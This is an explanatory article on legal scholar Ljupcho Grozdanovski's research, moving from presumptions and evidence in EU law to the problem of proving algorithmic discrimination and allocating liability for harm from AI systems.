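# Ljupcho Grozdanovski's path from evidence in EU law to AI liability

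## Legal training and the doctorate on presumptions in EU law

Ljupcho Grozdanovski is a legal scholar at the University of Liège in Belgium who studies how the parties to a dispute under European Union (EU) law prove the facts they rely on, and what they are entitled to when they cannot get at those facts. Since 2022 Grozdanovski has held a permanent research post there with the Belgian research fund FNRS, working on disputes over harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Before that, Grozdanovski spent about ten years working on EU law, centred on a doctorate on presumptions. A presumption is a rule that treats one fact as established once someone has proved another, usually until the other side disproves it.

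### From Strasbourg to Geneva

Grozdanovski was born in North Macedonia and studied law at the University of Strasbourg. The biography at the Brussels School of Competition lists a bachelor's degree in 2006, a master's in international law and European studies in 2007 and another in EU law in 2008. Grozdanovski was a teaching and research assistant at the University of Geneva's Centre for European Legal Studies from 2009 to 2014, and also taught EU procedural law at the Université Jean Moulin (Lyon 3) in 2011-2012.

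Grozdanovski completed the doctorate at Aix-Marseille University in 2015, under Valérie Michel of Aix-Marseille and Christine Kaddous of Geneva. It earned the highest honours and a prize for the best thesis in European law at Aix-Marseille in 2014-2015. In 2016 the French national universities council qualified Grozdanovski in public law for the grade of *maître de conférences*, roughly a tenured lecturer. Grozdanovski then did postdoctoral work in the chair of European and competition law at Neuchâtel (2016-2018) and, from May 2017, at the Geneva centre again.

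Grozdanovski's publications from those years are mostly typical of a young EU lawyer. *Chronique de la législation de l'Union européenne* (2009) surveyed new EU legislation for a French-language journal. A short Geneva note, *Le rôle du juge national dans la garantie du droit aux congés payés* (2012), covered the role of national judges in securing the right to paid leave, and more notes appeared in the centre's yearly collection, *Actualités du Centre d'études juridiques européennes* (2013). The profile that the centre (CEJE) posted after 2017 lists Grozdanovski's fields as constitutional and procedural law, free movement, competition, State aid, tax and external relations. It does not mention AI, an interest that dates from a postdoctoral project on AI and work at Liège in 2019-2020.

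### How a party proves a fact in an EU dispute

The EU has no code of evidence, and its treaties have never empowered the legislature to write one. Someone who relies on EU law before a national court therefore proves the case under that country's own rules. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, intervenes when those rules make an EU right practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise. It did so in *San Giorgio*, where an Italian rule let traders recover unlawful charges only if they had documents showing that they had not passed the charges on to customers. The EU's own courts in Luxembourg start from freedom of proof in cases brought directly to them, so no fixed list sets out which evidence counts or how much is enough.

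In nearly every legal system, the claimant normally carries the burden of proof, the duty to prove a disputed fact. If the evidence leaves the judge unsure, the party with the burden loses on that point, so the outcome of many disputes depends on who carries it. The standard of proof is a separate rule that sets how sure the judge has to be.

A presumption changes what the party with the burden of proof has to prove. According to *Legal presumption (judicial review)*, from ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, once a party proves one fact, the law treats a second fact as established and the burden reverses. The opponent can dispute the first fact or, failing that, show that the second is false even though the first is true. Some presumptions do not let the opponent disprove the second fact. In *Otero Ramos*, the Court of Justice rejected a rule that treated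 an employer's declaration about the working conditions of female staff as conclusively true, because the rule deprived the principle of equality between men and women of practical effect.

Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights underlies these rules. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 47*, anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated has a right to an effective remedy before a tribunal. The article also guarantees a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time before independent and impartial judges, the chance to have a lawyer, and legal aid for those who need it to get effective access to justice. It contains no rule on evidence, but the Court of Justice has derived evidentiary rights from the idea of a fair trial, including equality of arms, which means that neither party may be at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case, including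 its evidence.

Equality of arms is part of procedural fairness, which concerns how a court decides a dispute rather than whether the result is fair. A procedure can be unfair even if the court reaches the right answer, for example when the court has refused to let one side see the documents.

### An illustration: the parent company and the cartel

Competition law has a well-known presumption. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, found that four subsidiaries of the Dutch group Akzo Nobel had taken part in a cartel. It wanted to hold the parent liable for the fine as well, which was EUR 20.99 million according to Soulier Avocats' *Joint and several liability of parent companies for infringements of competition rules*. The parent had not joined the cartel itself, so its liability depended on whether it formed a single economic unit with its subsidiaries. That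 in turn depended on whether it had exercised "decisive influence" over their market conduct.

Proving that directly is hard. The Commission would have to show that the subsidiary, in the wording of a case-law digest by Lexploria, "carries out, in all material respects, instructions given to it" by the parent. Any evidence of this would be in the group's own files and its managers' memories.

The presumption gives the Commission a shorter route. It has to prove that the subsidiary broke the rules and that the parent owned all of its capital, which is a matter of record. From that ownership the Commission can presume decisive influence, with "no other elements being necessary", as European Sources Online summarised the ruling. To rebut the presumption, the parent has to produce evidence about the economic, organisational and legal links within the group which shows that the two companies were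 not one unit. Akzo Nobel tried to do this, but the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber)* (2009) confirmed the presumption. According to the Court's own summary, an examination of the links between the holding company and its subsidiaries did not overturn it.

It makes sense to ask the parent for the evidence, because it knows how its group works and the Commission does not. But the parent must then prove a negative, that it did not direct a company it fully owned and could have directed at any time. *The Akzo presumption; rebuttable in theory, but conclusive in practice?* (2018), a dissertation on the rule, raises this objection in its title.

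Later cases give the objection some support. The EU courts extended the presumption to parents that hold almost all of the capital. Arkema, a chemicals company, argued that it had not followed any policy laid down by its parent Elf Aquitaine, but the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, rejected the plea. The New Law Journal's *Shell Petroleum NV and other companies v European Commission* reports a case in which the parent again had to rebut the presumption, and the difficulty of doing so was not enough to make the presumption unlawful. Air Liquide succeeded, but only on a point of procedure. As Soulier Avocats explain, the General Court faulted the Commission for calling the company's evidence insufficient without giving reasons, but did not assess the evidence itself. These few cases cannot show that rebuttal never succeeds, but they do show how far a rule about proof can determine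 who pays before anyone argues about what happened inside the company.

### The thesis and the book

Rules of this kind are scattered across EU law, and Grozdanovski's thesis treated them as one subject. According to the Jean Monnet Program's *Ljupcho Grozdanovski*, a profile from New York University (NYU), the thesis analyses the notion of presumption through the theory of legal evidence and works out the principles governing how parties put forward presumptive evidence, how judges assess it and how opponents rebut it. A biography accompanying a later talk by Grozdanovski goes further, crediting the thesis with "a comprehensive framework of analysis".

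The thesis covers both substantive and institutional law, a combination that matters for his later work. The rule on parent companies is substantive because it helps decide whether a business broke the law. In institutional law, the most important presumption is that acts of the EU institutions are lawful until a court finds otherwise. This protects the public authority, since a private party challenging a regulation starts with the presumption against them.

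Anthemis published the book *La présomption en droit de l'Union européenne* in February 2020, according to the University of Liège. Grozdanovski took the subject beyond the EU in a journal article, *Le probable, le plausible et le vrai* (2020), or "the probable, the plausible and the true", subtitled as a contribution to the general theory of presumption in law. Presumptions are hard to place in just one of these three categories. For example, a parent company that fully owns a subsidiary probably directs it, and the court then proceeds as if this were true.

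### A "code of evidence" for the EU

Grozdanovski's next project expanded from presumptions to evidence as a whole. In 2020/21 he held an Emile Noël Fellowship at NYU's law school, in a programme directed by the EU law scholars Joseph Weiler and Gráinne de Búrca. He presented the project plan there on 1 October 2020 as *The Code of Evidence of the EU*. The title is a little provocative, since the EU has no such code.

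The Jean Monnet Program page sets out two questions. The first is whether the EU has its own concept of evidence that reflects the peculiar nature of its legal order. The second is whether there can be an EU law of evidence at all when the EU has neither codified nor harmonised procedure. If so, that law would exist in substance, spread across judgments and individual pieces of legislation, although no legislature enacted it as a whole.

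Grozdanovski planned to work in two stages. He would first use theories of legal truth, rhetoric, reasoning, justice and European integration to identify the principles that govern evidence in EU law. Some of these principles concern substance, such as the line between fact and law or the weight of a piece of evidence. Others concern procedure (who carries the burden of proof, and how convincing the proof must be), how courts divide the work of finding facts, and the rights and values that a fair procedure serves. He would then inventory every kind of evidence in EU law to test an old assumption that all evidence is either direct or indirect. A signed cartel agreement is direct evidence of the cartel, while an inference from share ownership to control is indirect evidence, the kind his thesis studies.

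In the project description, Grozdanovski wrote that lawyers had traditionally treated the administration of justice in the EU as a matter of law. The project was timely because new technologies and new economic and political realities were raising more and more problems about establishing facts. The later biography describes the aim as a "(fairness-based) general theory of evidence in EU law". This puts more stress on fairness than the original plan, in which procedural rights and values were one item among several.

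### Evidence as a filter

In *Evidence as enabler - or filter* (2024), Grozdanovski applies the fairness-based approach to a concrete problem, "direct actions", which are the cases that private parties bring straight to the EU courts against EU institutions. The chapter appears in a volume edited by Melanie Fink of Leiden University. In *Redressing Fundamental Rights Violations by the EU* (2024), Fink asks whether the EU has outgrown a system of remedies whose essentials date from 1957.

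Grozdanovski's standard is a party's procedural abilities, the things a person must be able to do to take a real part in a trial, such as understanding the evidence, responding to it and presenting their own. On this view, a right to sue is worth little if the law requires proof that hardly anyone can supply. Grozdanovski reads Article 47 the same way, since it combines the right to a remedy with the guarantees of a fair trial.

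In an action for annulment, a private party asks the court to strike down an EU act. Unless the act is addressed to them, applicants generally have to prove that it concerns them directly and individually. The test for individual concern comes from *Plaumann*, a 1960s case in which a German importer of clementines objected to a Commission decision on import duties. The importer argued that few firms were in that trade, but the argument failed because anybody could start importing clementines. Applicants had to show that something set them apart from everyone else, much as if the decision had named them. In *Jégo-Quéré*, a fishing company failed the test although it was arguably the only one whose vessels and nets a new regulation covered. Some applicants have met the test, including a Spanish maker of sparkling wine that challenged a rule reserving a label for French and Luxembourg producers.

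Claimants seeking damages face similar difficulties. They must prove harm, a causal link and a sufficiently serious breach of EU law. Where the institution had wide discretion, a sufficiently serious breach means that it manifestly and gravely exceeded the limits of that discretion. Harm can be just as hard to prove. A banana importer submitted an auditor's certified statements of its costs, but its claim failed for lack of sufficient proof of loss.

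Grozdanovski's main criticism is that the Court of Justice strikes down national rules that make proof excessively difficult, as in *San Giorgio*, yet tolerates requirements of its own that are hardly easier to meet. Grozdanovski calls the result "two-speed effective judicial protection". When Advocate General Jacobs, one of the Court's advisers, proposed that applicants need only show a substantial adverse effect on their interests, the judges declined. They pointed to other routes, chiefly a challenge in a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. Grozdanovski replies that having a second remedy does not justify making the first one nearly unusable.

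The reply is partly fair, but the comparison with national law is less close than it appears. Grozdanovski himself says that *San Giorgio* and *Otero Ramos* concerned rights other than access to a court, and that a uniform standard for national and EU procedures is more an aspiration than a binding requirement. His criticism therefore supports a charge of inconsistency, which is less serious than a breach of Article 47. The case law is also mixed. In a dispute over the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, the Court accepted that a directive could directly concern a company before any member state had put it into national law. It also linked the company's access to documents to equality of arms. Grozdanovski welcomed the judgment but thought it too early to call it a trend.

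Grozdanovski gives two reasons why the Court keeps such demanding requirements. The first is its confidence that some other procedure is always available. The second is a presumption his doctorate had already covered: judges strongly assume that the EU legislature acts lawfully, so they see little need for many opportunities to prove otherwise.

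## The first work on AI: proving discrimination by a hiring algorithm

Grozdanovski first studied AI in relation to work and recruitment, through a project on AI and the labour market during a David-Constant postdoctoral post at Liège in 2019-2020. Grozdanovski's first article on AI appeared in 2021 in the *Common Market Law Review*, a journal of EU law. According to the University of Liège, the idea of linking AI with justice and evidence came after that article.

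The example behind this work was a recruitment tool at Amazon. According to Carter (2024), in *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates*, the company had trained the model on past résumés, mostly from men, and the model marked down résumés containing words with female connotations. Amazon abandoned the tool a year after launch. Grozdanovski (2021), in *In Search for Effectiveness and Fairness in Proving Algorithmic Discrimination*, asked how anyone could prove such discrimination in court. The obstacle is algorithmic opacity, the difficulty of finding out why an AI system produced a given output.

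### A rejected applicant goes to court

Suppose a woman applies for a technical job, an AI system ranks the applications, and she learns only that she did not make the shortlist. Directive 2006/54 prohibits sex discrimination in recruitment. It is one of the EU's "Equality Directives", which share a rule on proof. Under this rule, she must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. If the court finds them sufficient, the burden of proof moves to the employer, who must prove that there was no discrimination. Grozdanovski's doctorate dealt with presumptions of this kind.

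The Court of Justice developed the rule before the EU legislature enacted it. In *Danfoss*, an equal-pay case from 1989, employees could not see how their employer had worked out their pay supplements. The Court let them rely on average figures showing that women earned less than men. It reasoned that employees would otherwise have no workable way to enforce equal pay in court (quoted in Academy of European Law [ERA], 2024). Claimants can therefore bring a claim over an opaque system if they can get figures on its results.

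She has to show different things for direct and indirect discrimination. Discrimination is direct if the employer treated her worse because she is a woman. An employer's own statements can be evidence of direct discrimination, as in *Firma Feryn*, where a company openly said that it did not want to recruit immigrants. Discrimination is indirect if a criterion looks neutral but puts women at a particular disadvantage. Statistics can be enough to show that disadvantage. In *Moreno*, a dispute over Spanish pension rules for part-time workers, it mattered that about 80% of those workers were women.

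Grozdanovski returned to the problem in a 2025 article in *AI and Ethics*. It gives the example of a woman who applies for an executive post after several years at home with her children. In an interview, the recruiter keeps pressing her about the gap. She could present this to a judge as evidence, together with statistics on how mothers fare in the labour market, though Grozdanovski calls it a long shot. If an AI system draws up the shortlist before any interview, she never meets a recruiter whose attitude she could observe. She would need the lists of successful and rejected candidates, and would have to find out what the people on each list had in common.

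Even the lists may not be enough. In another of Grozdanovski's examples, a bank's system favours loan applicants from certain neighbourhoods, which happen to be mostly white. A rejected applicant who saw every approved loan would still not know to check the addresses, or that address stood in for ethnic background.

If the applicant shifts the burden of proof, the employer may also struggle to meet it. To justify indirect discrimination, an employer must show that the criterion served a legitimate aim and was an appropriate and necessary way of pursuing it. A recruiter who bought the software and saw only a ranking may not know what the criterion was. The defences to direct discrimination are narrower, and in recruitment they are largely limited to a genuine requirement of the job.

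Grozdanovski and Carter disagree somewhat about whom opacity hurts at this second stage. Grozdanovski thinks it hurts the employer, who has to justify a choice nobody can explain. Carter finds that in direct discrimination the claimant can't get past the first stage, while in indirect discrimination most of the difficulty arises after the burden has shifted, when the employer can point to objective factors unrelated to sex. Much depends on whether the judge accepts a general assurance that the software predicts good performance, in which case opacity helps the employer, or insists on knowing the actual criterion, in which case it hurts.

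### Can she make the recruiter talk?

The Equality Directives contain no right to demand evidence from the other side. In two cases unrelated to AI, the Court of Justice considered whether to read such a right into them.

In *Kelly* (2011), an Irish university had refused a man a place on a master's course. He believed he was better qualified than the least qualified woman admitted, and he wanted the other candidates' files to prove it. The Court held that the directive then in force gave him no specific right to see them, but that a refusal to disclose could in some cases undermine the directive's purpose. It left national courts to decide when.

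*Meister* (2012) concerned a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. She asked whether it had hired someone else, and on what basis. The Court again found no right to the information, but it told national courts to consider all the circumstances. A recruiter's refusal to give any information can be one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination.

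The two rulings therefore give applicants some help. A company that won't even confirm whether it used an AI system takes some risk in court. But its silence is only one factor, and it can avoid the risk by disclosing a little.

The 2021 article went further, concluding that algorithmic discrimination "seems impossible to prove" and therefore falls outside EU discrimination law in practice. That is too strong, since at the end of 2020 a court in Bologna ruled for Italian trade unions that had sued the delivery company Deliveroo. According to Carter, Deliveroo's system gave lower rankings to riders who had cancelled bookings or been less active, without considering their reasons, and the court found this indirectly discriminatory. Outsiders can also test a system without access to its inner workings. Xenidis (2021), in *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination*, describes an experiment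 in which researchers placed job advertisements on Facebook, all with the same target audience. In the most extreme results, Facebook showed supermarket cashier jobs to an audience that was 85% female, and lumberjack jobs to one that was 90% male.

Neither example helps the lone applicant much. The unions in Bologna knew broadly what the system measured, and the researchers could run the same test many times, but the applicant has one rejection and no access to the software. Grozdanovski's claim holds best for people in her position.

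### Three possible responses

Grozdanovski presented the argument on 3 June 2021 at an online seminar hosted from Budapest. MILAB, Hungary's national AI laboratory, announced the seminar in *In search of effectiveness and fairness in proving algorithmic discrimination* (2021). Vida's account, *In Search of Effectiveness and Fairness in Proving Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), sets out three options that Grozdanovski weighed there.

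The most drastic option was to presume discrimination whenever an employer recruits by algorithm. Grozdanovski rejected it because it would do too much harm to businesses that want to use a helpful technology. A better reason to reject it comes from Grozdanovski's earlier field, evidence in EU law. Employers could rebut the presumption only by showing how the system chose, and the system is too opaque for them to do that, so the presumption would be rebuttable only in theory. Critics say much the same about the presumption that a parent company controls a subsidiary it fully owns.

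By Grozdanovski's account, most scholars and courts preferred to leave the law alone. The objection on the claimant's side was that the law should not demand evidence that a party cannot get. The objection on the employer's side was that current law treats an AI system as an object and holds its user responsible for whatever it does. The employer cannot answer that the system made the discriminatory choice by itself, and has to justify a difference in treatment that it may not understand.

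The remaining option, which Grozdanovski chose, was to reinterpret existing EU law to meet the requirements of a fair trial. Its practical advantage is that courts could begin without waiting for new legislation. Xenidis also looked for answers in existing law, but she asked whether its categories fit what algorithms do, for instance when a system disadvantages black women in particular while the law examines sex and race separately. Grozdanovski asked how a victim proves the case once the category fits.

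When the audience in Budapest raised the conflict between business interests and fairness, Grozdanovski favored fairness. The proposal has one part for each party to the case.

### For the applicant: evidence through data protection law

The first remedy is a right of access to evidence. Discrimination law does not contain one, so Grozdanovski proposed reading it together with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the passage that Vida reproduces, Grozdanovski derives three duties for recruiters from it:

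- before the selection, to tell candidates what kind of recruitment it is and explain how the algorithm functions;
- afterwards, to provide human intervention and explain the reasons for the particular decision (a post hoc explanation);
- throughout, to process personal data in line with EU law, including the ban on discrimination.

The information would help an applicant with the first stage of a discrimination claim. If a recruiter had to disclose that the system learned from past hiring in a male-dominated field, the applicant could look for statistics on that field and use them to raise the presumption of discrimination.

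Article 22 is a narrow base for all this. It guarantees human intervention and a chance to give one's point of view and contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, which guides interpretation but does not create duties by itself. The duty to inform people in advance fits better in Articles 13 to 15, which require "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the third duty largely repeats other parts of the GDPR. Grozdanovski's 2025 article also takes its distinction between explanations before and after a decision from work by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, which is awkward because they used it in 2017 to argue that the GDPR gives no right to have a particular decision explained.

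Article 22 also applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not cover a rejection if a recruiter looked at the shortlist first. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human oversight counts only if it is more than a "token gesture". Grozdanovski points out that the applicant might therefore have to prove that the recruiter approved the list without really reviewing it, which a recruiter would be unlikely to admit.

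### What the Court and the AI Act did to the first remedy

Two later rulings strengthened the GDPR route, though neither concerned hiring. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By analogy, an AI ranking of job candidates could still fall under Article 22 even if a human signs off on the final decision, and an outside firm that scores candidates might owe them duties of its own.

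*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) came closer to requiring the explanation Grozdanovski had wanted. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result, in a form she could understand, so a complex formula was not enough. If the company invoked trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests. The 2021 article was right about where the law was heading but relied too heavily on Article 22, since the Court based this right on Article 15.

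Grozdanovski is less impressed with the rulings. The 2025 article argues that *SCHUFA* gives little guidance on what an explanation must contain, and that *Dun & Bradstreet* deals mostly with the explanation's format. The first point is fair, because the court in *SCHUFA* was deciding a different question. The second understates *Dun & Bradstreet*, which requires an account of how the system used a person's own data. That ruling still does not give a rejected applicant the other candidates' data, which she may need for a comparison.

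By then Grozdanovski had largely turned to Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law regulating AI systems according to risk. The article lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, a category that includes recruitment systems. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Grozdanovski writes that, with this provision in place, the 2021 reading of the GDPR "no longer has priority", at least for high-risk systems.

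Article 86 has the advantage of also covering decisions in which a human took a real part. Grozdanovski adds that it asks for an explanation people can give, because recruiters can say why they trusted a ranking even if they cannot say how the system produced it. But such an answer may be of little use to the applicant, since "We found the tool reliable" does not show whether the tool marked down women. Applicants can also use the right only against the system's user, so a claim against a software maker would have to rely on the GDPR. And Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, which leaves the boundary between it and the GDPR unsettled.

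Grozdanovski's main worry is that the conditions for getting an explanation may be circular. The applicant must have suffered a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she has to prove the harm to her rights first, she needs the evidence that the explanation was supposed to provide. Courts could avoid this by presuming a significant effect whenever someone uses a high-risk system, but Grozdanovski fears this would lead to a flood of requests.

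The circle may be easier to break than that, because losing a job opportunity is a significant effect in itself, and the applicant knows about it. The data protection guidelines that Grozdanovski cites for the similar wording in the GDPR give automated recruitment as an example of such an effect. Article 86 also refers to an impact on rights that the person "considers" adverse, which is hard to reconcile with requiring her to prove discrimination. No court had settled the point when Grozdanovski wrote.

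### For the employer: blaming the algorithm

As a second, more unusual remedy, Grozdanovski proposed a defence for employers who can prove that the algorithm developed the bias autonomously. According to Vida, liability could then move to the producer. The proposal challenges what Grozdanovski later called, in the University of Liège profile, the "age-old dogma" that a human agent is always behind a harmful act. The concern for defendants recurs in later work on the EU's liability directives, including Grozdanovski's *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*.

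This defence would be hard to prove, though it seems fair to a small firm that bought a popular product in good faith. To show that the bias arose inside the system, an employer needs to know how the system works, but the defence is justified on the ground that employers do not. The line between an autonomous bias and any other kind is also unclear. In Budapest, Grozdanovski distinguished biases already present in the data from those that a system develops through learning. The bias in Amazon's tool seems to be of both kinds, since the tool learned to penalise women from a record of mostly male applications. And because Amazon both made and used the tool, the defence would have moved liability from Amazon as user to Amazon as maker.

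Existing case law is a bigger obstacle. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch employer turned down a pregnant applicant for financial reasons. The Court of Justice held that a breach of the ban on sex discrimination was enough to make an employer fully liable, without proof of fault and without the excuses available in national law. The defence that the software discriminated and the employer could not have known looks much like such an excuse, so courts could hardly adopt it merely by reinterpreting the law.

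The victim would also have to pursue the producer. The Revised Product Liability Directive makes producers liable without fault for defective products, including software. But Grozdanovski notes that it covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, not discrimination by itself. In 2025, the European Commission dropped the proposed AI Liability Directive, which might have supported a fault-based claim. The victim would have to rely mainly on national fault law to sue a company she never dealt with. In Budapest, Grozdanovski acknowledged that the legal consequences of shifting liability to producers still needed working out.

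Some remedies also make sense only against the employer. ERA notes that in *Firma Feryn* the Court mentioned orders to stop a discriminatory practice. A software producer cannot stop a company from using a ranking the company has already bought. A better version of the defence might keep the employer answerable to the applicant and let it recover any compensation it pays from the producer.

### Who accepted the risk?

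Grozdanovski returned to the question of agency in 2022, in a conference talk, *The Issue of Non-Human Agency and Liability in Cases of AI-Related Harm*, and in an article on "algorithmic agency" in the French journal *Réseaux*. The article proposed that when nobody proves that a human caused the harm, whoever accepted the risk should pay.

This rule partly closes the gap left by the 2021 defence. A court could accept that no person had chosen to discriminate and still order someone to compensate the victim. The rule also avoids making the algorithm a defendant, which would be pointless because it has no money. But it is hard to decide who accepted the risk. A producer accepts it by selling a system that may pick up biases, but so does an employer who lets that system screen applicants, especially after the publicity about Amazon. If choosing to use the tool counts as acceptance, the employer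 still has to pay, and the defence Grozdanovski had proposed a year earlier offers little protection.

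## The FNRS post and the research projects at Liège

In October 2022, the same year as the article on algorithmic agency, Grozdanovski became a research associate (*chercheur qualifié*) of the FNRS, which funds researchers at Belgium's French-speaking universities. The post is permanent and mainly for research, so Grozdanovski no longer depended on fixed-term contracts. Grozdanovski also teaches a seminar on European law, big data and AI, according to the biography at the Brussels School of Competition.

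Grozdanovski came to the post after teaching EU and international law at the University of Nantes. The Brussels School of Competition's biography dates the move to 2020/21, while the biography for a later talk gives 2021-2022. The later date is more likely, because Grozdanovski spent 2020/21 on the NYU fellowship. The slides for *Of Hypothesis and Facts* (2022), a talk given on 20 May 2022 with the Liège doctoral researcher Jérôme De Cooman, also still list Grozdanovski as *maître de conférences* at Nantes. The biography for the later talk mentions a research visit planned for 2024 to Oxford's Ethics in AI Institute, on procedural fairness and explanations of harmful AI outputs, but it is unclear whether the visit took place.

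### The danger of a double standard

When the University of Liège announced the appointment, Grozdanovski justified the research programme by pointing to the danger of a "double standard" of judicial protection, in which people in disputes over AI would have less protection than people in ordinary disputes.

This can happen without anyone intending it, because courts apply the same rules of evidence to both kinds of dispute, and those rules assume that someone can trace the harm to a human act. A cyclist hit by a car can normally question the driver and call witnesses to what the driver did. If software was steering, there may be no human decision for a witness to describe. The warning also covers defendants, who may be unable to show that they were not responsible.

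If the same rules protect parties less in AI disputes, those parties need extra rights to be as well protected as parties to other disputes. In his later projects, Grozdanovski calls this a "needs-based" theory of procedural fairness.

The weak point is the comparison with ordinary disputes, which do not have a single standard either. Grozdanovski's chapter on direct actions describes people who can hardly ever prove what the EU courts require, even when no AI is involved. Patients harmed during complicated treatment often cannot find out what went wrong. A special regime for AI could create a double standard in the other direction, if a patient injured by a software-driven device could demand evidence that a patient injured by a conventional one could not. Grozdanovski wants protection to be the same whoever or whatever caused the harm, which seems to be a reason to extend some of the new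 rights beyond AI.

### JUST-AI

In 2023 the European Commission awarded Grozdanovski the label of Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence, which it gives to university centres for research and teaching on the EU. This led to JUST-AI, the Justice and AI centre at Liège, which Grozdanovski coordinates. The centre adopted the aim of the 2022 announcement, a standard of protection "not lower than that applied in 'ordinary' disputes". One branch of its work deals with evidence and fair-trial rights in liability cases, and the other examines whether EU legislation gives litigants the procedural abilities they need. According to JUST-AI's *Governance Board*, the people who run the centre come from law, sociology, political science and software engineering.

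The centre held its first summer colloquium on 24 and 25 June 2024. JUST-AI's *Protecting individuals in the age of AI* reports that Grozdanovski welcomed the global consensus on ethical AI but saw "a difference between theorizing fairness and operationalizing it in practice". Some speakers wanted to code fairness into AI systems or audit them over time. Julien Bois, a postdoctoral researcher at Liège, asked how far a few engineers should decide what counts as fair for thousands of people. Grozdanovski argued that some harm was inevitable whatever the safeguards, so people also needed a way to get compensation. Several researchers suggested that independent bodies could audit AI systems to gather evidence for compensation claims, even when the systems are opaque.

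### Asking experts what evidence matters

Three research projects connected with the centre concern nearly the same question: which evidence the parties should be entitled to see, present and explain when they argue about fault and causation.

The first project was PROXAI, which Grozdanovski leads with Christophe Dubois, a sociologist at Liège. Patrick Italiano is its research engineer. The plan in JUST-AI's *PROXAI* starts with a global consultation, in which respondents say which documents, witnesses and expert reports they consider most relevant and how much weight each should carry. The team then uses the answers to classify evidence. It also compares fair-trial safeguards in several national systems, EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights to find out how much disclosure and explanation a fair trial requires. The plan ends with a proposal for the procedural abilities that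 EU law should guarantee, either through amendments or through judges' interpretation of existing rules.

ALPINE is narrower and more practical. It runs for 48 months with funding from Liège's programme of concerted research actions, and Grozdanovski's partners are Julien Cabay, a law professor at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB) and Liège, and Ashwin Ittoo, a professor at HEC, Liège's management school. JUST-AI's *ALPINE* describes three stages:

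- a consultation of lawyers, judges, academics and data scientists in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and at the EU and Council of Europe;
- a legal comparison, which checks whether the law in those places gives litigants access to the evidence the experts consider essential, and where trade secrets stand in the way;
- an online "Procedural Compliance Checkpoint", with guidance on procedural rules, case law and exceptions to disclosure.

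The online tool is meant to help people anticipate legal problems with systems "they develop or deploy", so it is more obviously useful to companies than to people harmed by those systems. But a company that knows what a court may ask for could keep better records, which would also help claimants.

The third project, KNOW.THY.AI, also lasts 48 months and covers the same five countries and two European organisations, but the FNRS funds it. Cabay is again a partner. JUST-AI's *KNOW.THY.AI* sets a minimum of 140 expert respondents and specifies a statistical method, analysis of variance (ANOVA), to work out how much each item of evidence can prove. ANOVA compares the average scores of several groups and tests whether they differ by more than chance would explain, given the spread within each group. It could show, for example, whether experts rate access to training data more highly than testimony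 from a programmer, or whether judges and programmers rate that access differently.

A high average score would show that the respondents think an item of evidence would be persuasive, but not that they are right or that the evidence has helped a court find the cause of an accident. The numbers are also small for fine comparisons. Dividing 140 people evenly among five countries and two organisations gives 20 per group, or five each of legal practitioners, judges, programmers and academics if those professions are equally represented. Although the theory is about litigants' needs, the two 48-month projects plan to question experts, not people who have tried to bring a claim. PROXAI could help fill this gap, since JUST-AI said that its consultation would also seek the views of non-experts.

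KNOW.THY.AI also includes a doctoral project in computer science. The University of Liège's advertisement for the post, *Legal and Technical Limits to Judicial Protection in Litigation Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a database of rules and judgments on evidence, fair trials and trade secrets. The student would build it with language-processing methods and develop tools that inspect AI systems without infringing intellectual property. The joint supervisors are Grozdanovski, Cabay and the Liège computer scientist Christophe Debruyne. The inspection tools could matter more to litigants than the survey, because companies often refuse disclosure to protect their secrets. If an expert could test a system without publishing its code, a judge would have an option between full disclosure and none.

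As of mid-2026, the consultations do not seem to have led to any published findings. JUST-AI's *Job offer*, for a doctoral post in law starting in July 2026 at the earliest, lists the KNOW.THY.AI consultation among the work still to do. The centre's publications so far are mostly legal and theoretical.

### What the Commission did with its own consultation

Grozdanovski had already examined critically what a consultation can prove. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, an article in an American law journal, Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023) examined the evidence behind the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. EU rules on environmental and health risks generally have to rest on scientific evidence of harm. Grozdanovski and De Cooman concluded that the Commission had no comparable evidence for sorting AI systems by risk.

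The main public consultation ran from February to June 2020, on a policy paper in which the Commission had already outlined its approach. There were 1,216 respondents, and about 31% of them were individual EU citizens. According to their 2022 slides, Grozdanovski and De Cooman read all of the roughly 6,500 written comments and compared the answers with the proposal. They found these differences:

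| Subject | Consultations | 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems are "high-risk" | No agreement on the definition | Kept the Commission's definition |
| Who must meet mandatory requirements | No overwhelming majority for limiting them to high-risk systems | Limited them to high-risk systems |
| Form of the rules | Preference for separate rules by sector | One set of rules for all sectors |
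| Compensation | AI makes it harder for victims to obtain | No mechanism for use after harm has occurred |

Grozdanovski and De Cooman concluded that the consultation was a "pro-forma fact-finding enterprise" to support a choice the Commission had already made. In their view, the proposal came from policy aims and existing EU values and legislation. They called the proposal both risk-based and rights-based, since the risks it covered were mainly violations of fundamental rights, which are hard to measure. Their slides quote Quelle's remark that nobody can set the highest permissible impact on privacy at 2.5 "mg" per person per year.

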